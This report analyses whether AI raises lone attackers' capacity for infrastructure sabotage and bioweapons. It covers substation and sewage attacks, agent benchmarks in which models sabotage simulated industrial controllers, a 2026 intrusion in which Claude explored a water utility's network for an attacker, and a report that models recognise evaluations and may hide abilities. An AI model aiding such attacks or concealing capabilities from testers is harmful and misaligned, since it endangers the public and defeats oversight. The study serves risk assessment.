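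The January attack in Berlin cut power to about 100,000 people and 74 care homes. The outage was the city's longest since 1945, according to Frymark's *Consequences of the Berlin blackout*. Federal prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation, DW reports.

Nobody has established how many people carried out any of these four attacks, so they don't prove that one person could do as much. Another case suggests that such an attack doesn't take many people. ABC11's *Criminal investigation is ongoing a month after Moore County power grid attack* (2022) mentions that attacks on substations in Washington state on Christmas Day 2022 left 14,000 customers without power. Two men later pleaded guilty to the attacks, which they had carried out so they could burgle a business while the power was out.

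The FBI stopped two more ambitious plots. In February 2023 it arrested a neo-Nazi leader and a woman who were planning to attack several substations around Baltimore, and courts later sentenced them to 20 and 18 years in prison. In November 2024 it arrested the Tennessee man who had planned to attack a Nashville substation with an armed drone. In both cases the plotters had confided in people working for the FBI.

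### What AI adds on site

AI can speed up a saboteur's research. When the GAO tested four chatbots, two produced plans for attacks on the electrical grid. But the Moore County attack came three days after ChatGPT's release, so the attackers almost certainly didn't use it. A saboteur still has to go to the site, risk a long prison sentence, and get away afterwards.

In the formula for expected harm, the chance of doing some damage is already high once a person reaches the site, so AI can add little to it. AI could make more difference to the amount of damage if it helped someone choose a more important target. But a chatbot can only work from the information it has, and the attackers at Metcalf did a great deal of damage without causing a power cut.

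AI might also have helped the Baltimore and Nashville plotters stay hidden by answering some of their questions. But it couldn't have replaced everyone they talked to, because they wanted other people to take part.

### An insider in Queensland and a state team in Ukraine

The best-known case of one person sabotaging infrastructure through computers is from 2000. Vitek Boden had been site supervisor for about two years at the contractor that installed the sewer control system in Maroochy Shire, Queensland, Australia. He resigned, and the council twice declined to hire him.

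Over about two months, Boden drove around the area at least 46 times and sent false commands to the pumping stations. Abrams and Weiss report in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* that he spilled 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel. That was about 2% of what the sewers carried in a day, but it killed marine life and turned a creek black. He got two years in jail.

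Engineers first blamed the faults on the installation. Witnesses at the trial said the culprit knew the system better than the council's own technicians probably did. Boden also had stolen equipment and a program the contractor had written for that system, and the council had no cyber defences. A chatbot might have explained to an outsider how sewage pumps work, but it couldn't have supplied the equipment.

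The attackers of Ukraine's grid had no such head start. In December 2015, hackers from Russian military intelligence cut off about 225,000 customers for between one and six hours, until Ukrainian engineers went to the substations and switched the power back on by hand. A year later the hackers blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, says in one part of an essay that the hackers spent more than six months preparing inside the grid's networks, and in another that they spent a year and a half. Even six months of preparation is a lot of work for an outage that ended within hours.

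Measured in customer-hours without power, the Moore County attackers caused more disruption than the team behind the 2015 attack in Ukraine. About 35,000 customers in Moore County still had no power on the third day, which comes to more than two million customer-hours. The Ukraine attack caused at most 1.35 million (225,000 customers for six hours). Somebody who wants to black out one town has little reason to hack the grid. The advantages of hacking are that the attacker can stay in another country and reach many places without travelling to them.

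### Why each plant has to be learned

Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers run pumps, valves and heaters. A controller repeatedly reads its sensors, calculates the next commands and sends them to the machinery. If a tank is filling too quickly, the controller slows the pump, and the next reading shows whether that was enough.

An intruder who reaches a controller may see a long list of unlabeled numbers. One of them might set the speed of an important pump, but the same setting can have a different name or number on another make of controller, or in another plant that uses the same make. Changing the wrong number does nothing, and even changing the right one may have no lasting effect, because the controller keeps correcting the process. Separate protection may also shut the machinery down before it is damaged.

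The attacker needs to understand the equipment, how the plant's engineers set it up, and how the physical process responds. Boden had learned all this at work. The Russian hackers had to spend months inside the networks to learn it. This knowledge is partly tacit, and a general manual doesn't contain it.

### Can an AI agent learn the plant by itself?

In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could sabotage industrial control systems. They connected four commercial controllers to computer simulations of four industrial processes, such as heating a liquid or keeping several tanks at the right level. They gave each agent a harmful goal, a network connection to the controller and a description of the process, but no information about how engineers had set the controller up. Each agent had an hour and up to 100 actions, and it succeeded if it kept the simulated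 process in the harmful state for 30 seconds.

| Model | Successful runs out of 48 |
|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 38 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 |

In total, 75 of the 240 runs succeeded. The failures fit the explanation above. In 98 runs the agent never managed to read valid data from the controller. In another 62 it changed a number that mattered but couldn't cause or sustain the harmful state. The results also depended heavily on the make of controller. GPT 5.5 succeeded in all 12 runs on one make but in only six of 12 on another.

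GPT 5.5's result is still striking because it wasn't told how the controllers were set up. It experimented and adjusted based on the results. The need for months of study may therefore be less of a barrier than it was. OpenAI has since released much stronger models.

Attacking a real plant would be considerably harder. The agents started with access that a real attacker would have to gain first, and they received regular reports on the state of the process. The simulations were far simpler than a treatment works, and no operators were watching. Trial and error on a live plant could set off alarms or shut the machinery down before the agent had learned enough. Keeping a simulated process in a harmful state for 30 seconds is also much less serious than cutting off a town's water.

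Good tools can make up for a weaker model. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five models on 81 tasks based on modern substations. The models were good at reading configuration files but much worse at changing the settings of a live simulated device. On the live tasks, GPT-5.1 scored 60% with ordinary software and 98% with tools made for the purpose. Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, improved from about 26% to 82%. A specialist has to build such tools, but non-specialists could then use them, as beginners already do with ordinary hacking programs.

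Models also vary widely at planning attacks. Frenos, a company that sells security testing for industrial systems, had ten unnamed models plan attacks using information about a target. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three of them succeeded in about 90% of attempts, while three that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 18% to 32%. The best open-weight model succeeded in 36%. The models didn't have to carry out their plans.

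An AISI test covers more of the attack by simulating an intrusion that starts in ordinary computer systems and ends in an industrial control system. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview both failed because they got stuck in the ordinary systems. A later version of Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to gentic.news. Models have since become much better at breaking through company networks, as the Zero Energy results showed, so the ordinary systems are probably much less of an obstacle now.

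None of these tests measured uplift, because none had people try the same tasks with and without AI.

### Real attacks in 2026

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an intruder broke into several Mexican government organisations, including Monterrey's water and drainage utility, with help from Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Dragos, a company that sells industrial security, reports in *AI in the Breach* that the attacker asked Claude to explore the utility's office network, and Claude identified a server that connected that network to the industrial side. The attacker had shown no sign of knowing about control systems or looking for one.

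Claude then researched the product and tried and failed to log in. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got any further. Here AI supplied enough specialist knowledge to recognise a valuable target within hours, but not enough to get into it. Nobody knows whether the attacker was one person.

A much larger wave of attacks hit American water utilities that summer. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that more than 30 systems in Minnesota were among the targets. Some utilities told people to boil their water or began running their equipment by hand, according to *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026). By early August, sources had told ABC News of possible intrusions in at least a dozen states, without widespread disruption (*At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources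 say*, 2026). Officials suspected hackers backed by Iran. If they were right, these attacks show what a state can do, and a lone actor would probably manage less.

It is less clear how much AI contributed. On 19 August, five American agencies (the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned that unidentified hackers were using AI-generated scripts against a common make of controller. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, quotes them as saying that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required". But the activity was mainly reconnaissance and testing, according to *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI.

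Experts disagree about how much such preparation helps an attacker. Brian Proctor, the chief executive of Frenos, told Greig that reconnaissance is the first half of an attack that causes physical effects, and that the second half takes little effort once the first is done. Dragos is less alarmed, saying that it has not seen AI disrupt infrastructure by itself in any real attack and that current models offer nothing new that is specific to industrial systems.

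The results from Zhou and colleagues support each of them in part. The second half was hard for four of the five models, which reached the goal in only 37 of the 97 runs in which they had changed a number that mattered. GPT 5.5 reached it in 38 of 40 such runs. Proctor may therefore be right about the best models, at least for simple processes that nobody is watching.

### Why big blackouts are short and long ones are small

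Local power cuts are common, and storms cause far more of them than saboteurs do. Engineers generally design the main grid to keep supplying everyone if it loses any one large component, which is why the Metcalf attack caused no outage. Smaller local networks have fewer alternative routes, so one attack can cut off a district.

Repair crews then limit how long the district is without power. Proto Thema (2026) reports that crews in Berlin worked around the clock, made a temporary connection, and finished sooner than the authorities had forecast. Some of the largest components take a year or more to replace, so power companies keep spares and lend them to one another.

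Accidental failures have caused very large blackouts. One in 2003 cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and another in April 2025 cut off power to nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal. Most people had power again within a day or two, because automatic protection had disconnected the equipment before it suffered serious damage, so engineers could restart it.

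A blackout that is both national and long would require somebody to destroy equipment in many places faster than crews could repair it. A rough formula gives the number of places out of action at once:

**places out of action = successful attacks per day × days to repair each**

Suppose a saboteur damages one site every two days without getting caught, and each takes four days to repair. On average, only two sites are out of action at any time. To keep 100 out, the saboteur would have to attack 25 sites a day, or each repair would have to take 200 days.

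Even an army finds it difficult to shut down a country's power grid for weeks. Russia began striking Ukraine's grid with missiles and drones in October 2022. Over the next three years, the strikes caused long periods of rolling power cuts, but they didn't black out the whole country for weeks.

### What would have to change

A person who attacks infrastructure on site is limited mainly by being in one place at a time. A chatbot doesn't change that. Many cheap autonomous drones might, but the attacker would need explosives for all of them.

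One person could in principle use computers to attack hundreds of places at once. So far, the differences between plants have helped to prevent this, because an attacker has to learn each one separately. To take invented numbers, a skilled team that needs six months to learn one plant would need 50 years to learn 100. If an AI agent needed only a day per plant, 100 copies could learn all 100 in a day. The tests suggest that AI is reducing the labour of learning a plant more than any other part of the problem.

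The attacker would still have to get into all those plants and cause damage that lasts. If the equipment survives, staff can run it by hand while they clean up the computers, as some of the American water utilities did. That would be hard for a company that no longer had enough people who knew how to run it manually. The first few failures would also warn everyone else.

The attacks of July 2026 are the closest thing to a test of this. According to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*, hackers went after more than 100 targets in a month. The headline counts water systems but the summary counts controllers, so the number of utilities may be lower. Even 100 would be about 0.2% of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States. Most of these systems are separate, so a hacker can't turn off the nation's water by breaking into one.

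The grid is more connected, which lets a failure spread but also lets power companies route electricity around damage. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) describes a report that Iran-backed hackers had shut down a British power plant for four days that summer. The reported shutdown did not affect the country's wider power supply.

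## Are biological and chemical weapons a different case?

A contagious disease can keep spreading long after the attack, whereas a power cut ends when crews repair the equipment. Such a disease is the only weapon a lone actor might plausibly get that could kill millions of people. Chemical weapons, like bombs, don't multiply, so an attacker needs more of them to kill more people. Germs that don't pass from person to person, such as anthrax, have the same limit.

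So far, individuals have killed far fewer people with biological and chemical weapons than with fires and trucks. But if an attack could kill a million people, raising its yearly chance by one percentage point adds 10,000 expected deaths a year, nearly twice as many as terrorists killed worldwide in 2025.

### A short record with few deaths

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the most determined attempt by a non-state group to build biological and chemical weapons. It recruited scientists, and *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites an estimate that it spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction. Its biological weapons failed, but its nerve agent killed 14 people on the Tokyo underground in March 1995.

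Older accounts of the Tokyo attack give 12 or 13 deaths. The count rose to 14 in 2020, when a woman left severely disabled by the attack died. The cult's 1994 attack on the city of Matsumoto killed another eight people, bringing the total for the two attacks to 22. By comparison, al-Qaeda spent less than $1 million on the attacks of 11 September 2001. The man who set fire to the Daegu train had no organisation behind him and killed far more people than Aum did.

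David Manheim, a biosecurity researcher quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, thinks the Aum cult made a dangerous substance but never worked out how to release it effectively. With a better plan, the cult might have killed many more people, hundreds or possibly thousands.

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on biological defence for the US Army, had sent them alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone couldn't settle where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, even a lone expert with professional facilities killed only five people. But some of the letters told the recipients to take antibiotics, so the sender may not have been trying to kill as many people as possible.

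Al-Qaeda started a biological weapons programme in Afghanistan before 2001 but never produced a usable weapon. Its branch in Iraq added a toxic chemical to several truck bombs in 2006 and 2007. A CIA officer who worked against that network said the deaths were caused by the explosions, not the chemical. The Islamic State later controlled territory with millions of inhabitants, but its chemical weapons were still crude.

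This record may mean that these weapons are too difficult for almost anybody outside a government to make, or that the people who could make them have no wish to. US universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biology and medicine, and hardly any of those graduates have attacked anyone. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, which makes it hard to tell whether a lack of knowledge stops people. If it does, AI would make much more difference than if people have no wish to attack.

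### Three barriers to an epidemic

Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, tried to work out how much AI could raise the risk that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. He counts groups of up to five people as lone attackers and defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He identifies three technical barriers.

The attacker first needs a virus that would spread. Experts disagree about which known viruses would, partly because many people may already be immune to them. Even a good scientist would struggle to discover a new one. AI might make this step easier by bringing together scattered research or by helping to design a new virus.

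The attacker also has to obtain materials and work unnoticed for months. Righetti considers this the least difficult of the three, although suppliers and the police can interfere. AI could help with planning, as it does for other kinds of attack.

The last barrier is laboratory skill, which usually takes years of practice with a teacher. A chatbot that can diagnose a failed experiment might replace some of that teaching.

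The experts Righetti interviewed didn't think that any one barrier stops every attacker, or that removing one would guarantee success. So AI would increase the risk most if it weakened several barriers at once.

Chatbots could plausibly help most with planning and laboratory skill. Finding a virus depends more on biological design tools, AI programs that predict how a change to a protein or gene will affect it. Stanford scientists have used this kind of AI to design 16 working viruses that infect only bacteria. Users currently need considerable expertise to give these tools the right inputs and understand the results. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer that he expects AI agents to start running these tools for people within a few years.

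Design is less of an obstacle for chemical weapons because many poisons are already known. In 2022, researchers at a drug company used an AI model to propose thousands of potentially toxic molecules within hours, but Aum Shinrikyo's difficulties were with production and release.

### What would happen if AI weakened two of them?

Righetti imagines an AI system that passes two tests. In a controlled trial, it lets an extra 10% of people with science degrees make a virus as complex as influenza. It also helps people write attack plans that a panel of experts judges satisfactory. He then estimates how many people could make such a virus, what share of them would try, how likely an attempt is to start an epidemic, and how many people would die.

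| | Before AI passes the tests | After, with no new precautions |
|---|---|---|
| People who could make the virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Expected deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Expected deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 | 8,000 |

The reviewers were six experts on the subject and five superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. All these figures are middle estimates from very wide ranges. Righetti's range for the yearly chance after AI passes the tests is 0.15% to 13%, and the low end is no higher than his middle estimate for the yearly chance before AI passes them.

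On his middle estimates, an epidemic of this kind would happen about once every 670 years before AI passes the tests and once every 100 years afterwards. Most people alive today would probably never see one in either case, but the 12,000 extra expected deaths a year are more than double the number of people killed by terrorism worldwide in 2025. If AI also helped attackers find a suitable virus, he estimates 50,000 expected deaths a year.

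In the model, the number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are less likely to try. Righetti assumes that a biologist with a doctorate and laboratory experience is ten times as likely to try as someone with an ordinary science degree. This looks like the reverse of Amodei's suggestion that skilled people are less likely to want to kill on a large scale. Both could be right, since a virologist who does want to kill is much more likely than other would-be killers to think of using a virus.

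Righetti also assumes that AI doubles the share of non-experts who try. Without that assumption, the risk after AI passes the tests would be about half as large. He puts the share who try at well under one in a million a year for every group, and nobody can check such a number, so 1.0% shouldn't be treated as a measurement. The model is more useful for showing how much the estimate depends on a few guesses, and that even fairly cautious guesses produce a large expected toll.

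### A real laboratory, with and without AI

The trial by Hong and colleagues, of which Righetti was a senior author, is the best public evidence on whether AI can teach laboratory skill. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without their usual filters on dangerous biology. The novices had up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

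Nobody taught the novices how to do the tasks, and they couldn't ask other people for help. They had to choose the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

AI made no significant difference to the main result, which was the share of people who completed all three core tasks.

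| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| What the researchers had assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What experts and superforecasters had predicted | 27% | 12% |
| Completed the easiest core task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Same task, only people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The forecasts were far too high for both groups, and the forecasters expected a large benefit from AI that didn't appear. Righetti's reviewers were the same kinds of people, which is a reason to be careful with his estimates.

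The secondary results give more reason to think AI helped. On the easiest core task, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one in the table about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff. The gap among people who attended nearly every session is within that cutoff, but this comparison excludes those who gave up and was one of many. People with AI also completed the easiest core task about six days sooner.

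Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller stages and found that, for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the stage. So AI seems to have helped people start and get further, even though it didn't help more of them finish.

Part of the explanation is that the models made mistakes. They gave good step-by-step instructions for routine work, but often recommended the wrong things on a task that required more design. A novice can't easily tell a wrong answer from a right one. People who used the models more did no better on the easiest core task. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while the group without them became more convinced that AI would have helped.

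### What the trial could have missed

So few people finished all three tasks that the true effect on the completion rate could plausibly be anything from a fall of about ten percentage points to a rise of about seven. That makes Righetti's ten-point rise unlikely for the models of mid-2025, at least on these tasks. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026.

Some features of the trial probably made AI look less useful than it could be. The novices had only four hours of training in using it, and they weren't allowed to study at home. Four in ten of those with AI never gave the models a photograph of their work. A determined attacker could take a year, practise every day and learn which questions get good answers.

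Besides providing an equipped laboratory, the researchers made the work easier than a real attack by simplifying some of the tasks and separating them from one another, so nobody had to carry out a whole project.

The trial also measured an average for novices, but the most dangerous user of AI may be someone who already has some training. No trial with novices can detect how much AI helps such a person. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about skilled attackers than about beginners. An expert can spot a bad answer and ask a better question, so a model that hardly helps a student may help a disgruntled virologist a great deal.

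### Two or three times as likely to do what?

Amodei wrote that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested AI was "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. That seems quite different from the laboratory trial's result, although both concern models from the same months. He doesn't explain in the essay what people were succeeding at.

The estimate is most likely based on tests that Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) lists trials of how much AI helps people plan to acquire a biological weapon, along with attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, written virology tasks and knowledge questions. In an acquisition trial, participants write a plan and experts grade it, but nobody obtains or makes anything. If the estimate comes from trials like these, it means people wrote much better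 plans with AI, which is weaker evidence about whether they could carry them out.

The large gain that Zhang and colleagues found on computer-based tasks likewise had no counterpart in the laboratory trial.

Still, the laboratory trial is consistent with a doubling. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made people about 1.3 times as likely to complete the three core tasks, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35, which includes a doubling but not a tripling.

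Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help. It describes the decision as precautionary. This seems reasonable when a mistake could do so much harm, but it means the decision is not itself evidence that the model was dangerous.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, concerns help with making weapons that already exist, which roughly means giving less skilled people abilities that experts already have. The higher one, CB-2, concerns help with making new weapons, which roughly means increasing the harm that even the most capable people could do.

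In January 2026, Amodei thought that models without safeguards were probably approaching the point where they could guide someone with a science degree, but not one in biology, through the whole process of making a biological weapon. By 22 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company judged that the model's remaining weaknesses limited how well it could replace scarce human experts.

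Treating a model as over the threshold means applying the safeguards it would need if it were, even if no trial has shown novices making anything dangerous with it. Still, the change since 2025 is significant. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company said this September that its 2025 models had been "well below the threshold" for helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it could no longer give that assurance about its current models.

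The real attempts at misuse that Anthropic has reported involved scientists and don't look like the work of disturbed loners. The scientists got round its controls on which countries can use Claude and disguised the purpose of their research, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. One wanted help with a grant application for work that could have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. Such research can also lead to vaccines, and Anthropic wasn't sure what the scientists intended. Requests like this are hard to judge because the suspicious users with the most expertise also have the most plausible reasons for asking.

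In November 2026, Anthropic judged that a newer and stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed CB-2 either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results of a test that gave people 16 hours to work on a project involving a virus that infects bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they couldn't have done the work in that time without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without AI, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5.

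That is a large saving of time, though it is based on people's estimates rather than a comparison group. The quality of the work improved much less. No team's report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept overestimating how original its ideas were. An expert using the model would get through the reading and calculations much faster, but would still have to rely on their own judgement.

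Members of the public can't use Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they get Fable 5.2, the same model with strong safeguards on biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions. A lone attacker would therefore have to defeat the safeguards, or get access through an approved organisation, to use the capabilities the test measured.

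Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 doesn't cross the higher threshold, but he is less confident in the method. Each new model scores a little better than the last, and Anthropic decides whether the improvement is enough to cross the threshold, but he can't tell what score would have led to a different decision. Anthropic also updated the threshold itself in August, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

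His larger worry is that somebody will suddenly find a way round the models' remaining weaknesses, and he doubts that these tests would reveal it beforehand. This is a good objection, because the weaknesses that keep a model below the threshold may not be permanent. A user might, for instance, combine a model that has already passed its tests with another program that checks its judgement, and get much better results. Models are also increasingly able to recognise when they are being tested, Transformer reports, so their answers may not show everything they can do.

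A company that discovers such a method after releasing a model can tighten the safeguards if the model runs on the company's own computers, but not if people have already downloaded it.

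## Does AI help the police and other defenders as much as the attacker?

AI could make attackers more capable and still leave everyone safer if it helped defenders even more. When both sides get the same tools, one side often gains more than the other.

### When both sides improve

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when an attacker and a defender both invest more and the ratio between them stays the same. One of their models concerns software flaws. A program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, both at random. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the ones the defender missed. On average,

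**usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N**

Take a program with ten flaws, and suppose that both sides always find equally many.

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

In a system with ten flaws, if better tools let each side find two instead of one, the attacker gains, because the two sides will mostly find different flaws. If the tools let each side find all ten instead of five, the attacker has no flaw left to use, because the defender has found them all. Equal improvement helps the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and helps the defender after that.

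A much weaker attacker, who finds one flaw for every five the defender finds, also does best when the defender has found half of the flaws. Even then, the attacker has only half a usable flaw on average.

The model leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding, which defenders have to find faster than they appear. It also leaves out that attackers and defenders using similar AI will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore thought the short-run effect of automated tools was ambiguous, but that defenders would win in the long run if the tools became good enough.

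Finding flaws is only one part of a cyberattack. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine common arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. For example, attackers choose whom to strike and when, but defenders can watch their own networks and decide how to lay them out. Lohn expects AI to strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, and concludes that even within cybersecurity there is no single answer to whether AI favors attackers or defenders.

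### A crowd can't install an update

Defenders win in the ten-flaw model because they can eventually cover all ten flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a wall along a border, where half a wall is much less than half as useful as a whole one because attackers can walk around the end.

A software company can come close to protecting all its customers because it can fix a flaw once and send the fix to everyone, though some are slow to install it. A city has thousands of gatherings, and guards at one don't protect the others. Power companies also have to protect substations one at a time. Vaccines are the closest equivalent to a software fix for disease, but people have to develop, manufacture and inject them into one person after another while the disease spreads.

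In some contests, defenders may never reach the turning point. Suppose a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor works 80% of the time. On average, two missiles get through if ten come, and 20 get through if a hundred come. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could fire enough interceptors to stop every missile, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. They think, but are far from certain, that defensive drones might stop an entire swarm, since each drone can hover and take on several attackers in turn.

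The paper left terrorism and pathogens for later work. If its reasoning applies to them too, public places will probably remain on the part of the curve where growth on both sides helps the attacker. That is a reason for the police to look for the attacker before the attack, when they need to find one person rather than guard thousands of places.

The result also depends on who uses the technology and how. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that technologies have no fixed balance between offense and defense and that strategy and politics matter more, though it makes a partial exception for AI and biotechnology. The post is mostly about rivalry between states, but the point also applies to the police, because a record of somebody's plans protects people only if someone reads it and acts on it.

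### What a chatbot's records could reveal

Lone actors are hard to catch because they tell so few people about their plans. Library records may show who borrowed a book on explosives, but not why. A commercial chatbot's logs may contain the reason in the user's own words.

START's American data give a rough idea of how much this could help. If the 19 definite or possible lone wolves had succeeded only as often as the other plotters, two or three of them would have succeeded instead of 12. That reduction of nine or ten is larger than the seven extra complete successes AI could have added by preventing plotters' mistakes.

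The estimate is close to a best case. It assumes that lone plotters confide in a chatbot as freely as other plotters talk to people, and that somebody notices what they say. It also leaves out any plots that stay hidden because a chatbot replaced a human adviser.

### How companies decide whom to report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's process as of April. Software scans conversations and behaviour for signs of trouble. Trained reviewers then read the flagged material in context and can ban the user. Cases that suggest serious harm get a longer investigation, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk" to other people. *Helping people when they need it most*, which set out an earlier policy, said only that OpenAI "may" refer such cases to the police. Under that policy, OpenAI did not refer people at risk of harming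 themselves, out of respect for their privacy.

The hardest part is deciding what counts as an imminent threat. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will consider a referral. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the shooter's first account, which it closed in June 2025. O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. OpenAI had found the shooter's second account only after her name became public.

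*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day, from a service with hundreds of millions of users. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that OpenAI gave no baseline for judging the figure. It could mean that very few users are dangerous, or that OpenAI still misses most of the dangerous ones. To tell which, we would need to know what the police found when they followed up and how many attackers had used ChatGPT without being reported. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027.

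OpenAI has also announced measures that don't involve the police. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. Since July, it has alerted parents when it closes their teenager's account over violence, provided the parent's and teenager's accounts are linked (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). Ending a chat denies the user help and encouragement, but it may also lead them to use another service that monitors users less carefully.

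Anthropic reported two Claude conversations to the police within six weeks in late 2026, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). In one, a user allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Brinsa complains that Anthropic has published no threshold for such reports.

Canada may replace some of this discretion with law. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which the government introduced in June, would create a Digital Safety Act. Companies would need crisis protocols for chats about suicide, self-harm or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026). They would also have to describe their processes for notifying law enforcement, according to the law firm BLG (2026). This is a weaker duty than having to call the police, but it would let outsiders compare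 companies' thresholds for doing so.

### False alarms

Even a very accurate system produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something this rare. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, of whom 500 are planning an attack. Software flags 90% of the plotters and one in 1,000 of the other users. Human reviewers then forward 90% of the flagged plotters' cases and dismiss 99% of the other flagged cases. These numbers are invented, and real reviewers would probably be less accurate.

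| Stage | People planning an attack | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 500 | About 500 million |
| Software flags them | 450 | 500,000 |
| Reviewers refer them to the police | 405 | 5,000 |

The police would get about 12 false alarms for every real case, after the company's staff had read the conversations of half a million innocent people. The company could reduce the false alarms by reporting only users who name a target and a date, but it would then miss people who describe a massacre for months without naming either.

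False alarms can be harmful. The police may turn up at the home of a novelist, or of someone in a mental health crisis who was never going to hurt anyone. If people come to expect this, some will stop confiding in chatbots that might have persuaded them to get help.

Setting the threshold for reporting too high can lead to deaths, as Tumbler Ridge may have shown, but penalising companies only for missed cases could make them report customers too readily. An Epoch Times article on Bill C-34 argues that unclear duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue would give companies strong reasons to be cautious. They would face no comparable penalty for wrongly reporting a customer.

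Companies have no record of chats with open-weight models that people run on their own computers, so no referral threshold helps in those cases, though the police may find the chats if they seize the computer. Such models are easy to get. Byman and Subrahmanian counted 368,944 text-generating models on one public website in May 2026, although many models on such sites are variants of one another. So far, the attackers in the best-known cases have used ordinary commercial chatbots, perhaps because they were convenient or because the attackers didn't expect anybody to look at their chats. If referrals are publicized, more careful attackers could switch to open-weight models.

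### Sorting tips and finding plots

Security services often have a warning before an attack and fail to act on it. In January 2018, a caller told the FBI's tip line about a young man who killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, less than six weeks later. The FBI never passed the warning to its local office. The agency has since used AI to rank tips so that staff read the most urgent ones first.

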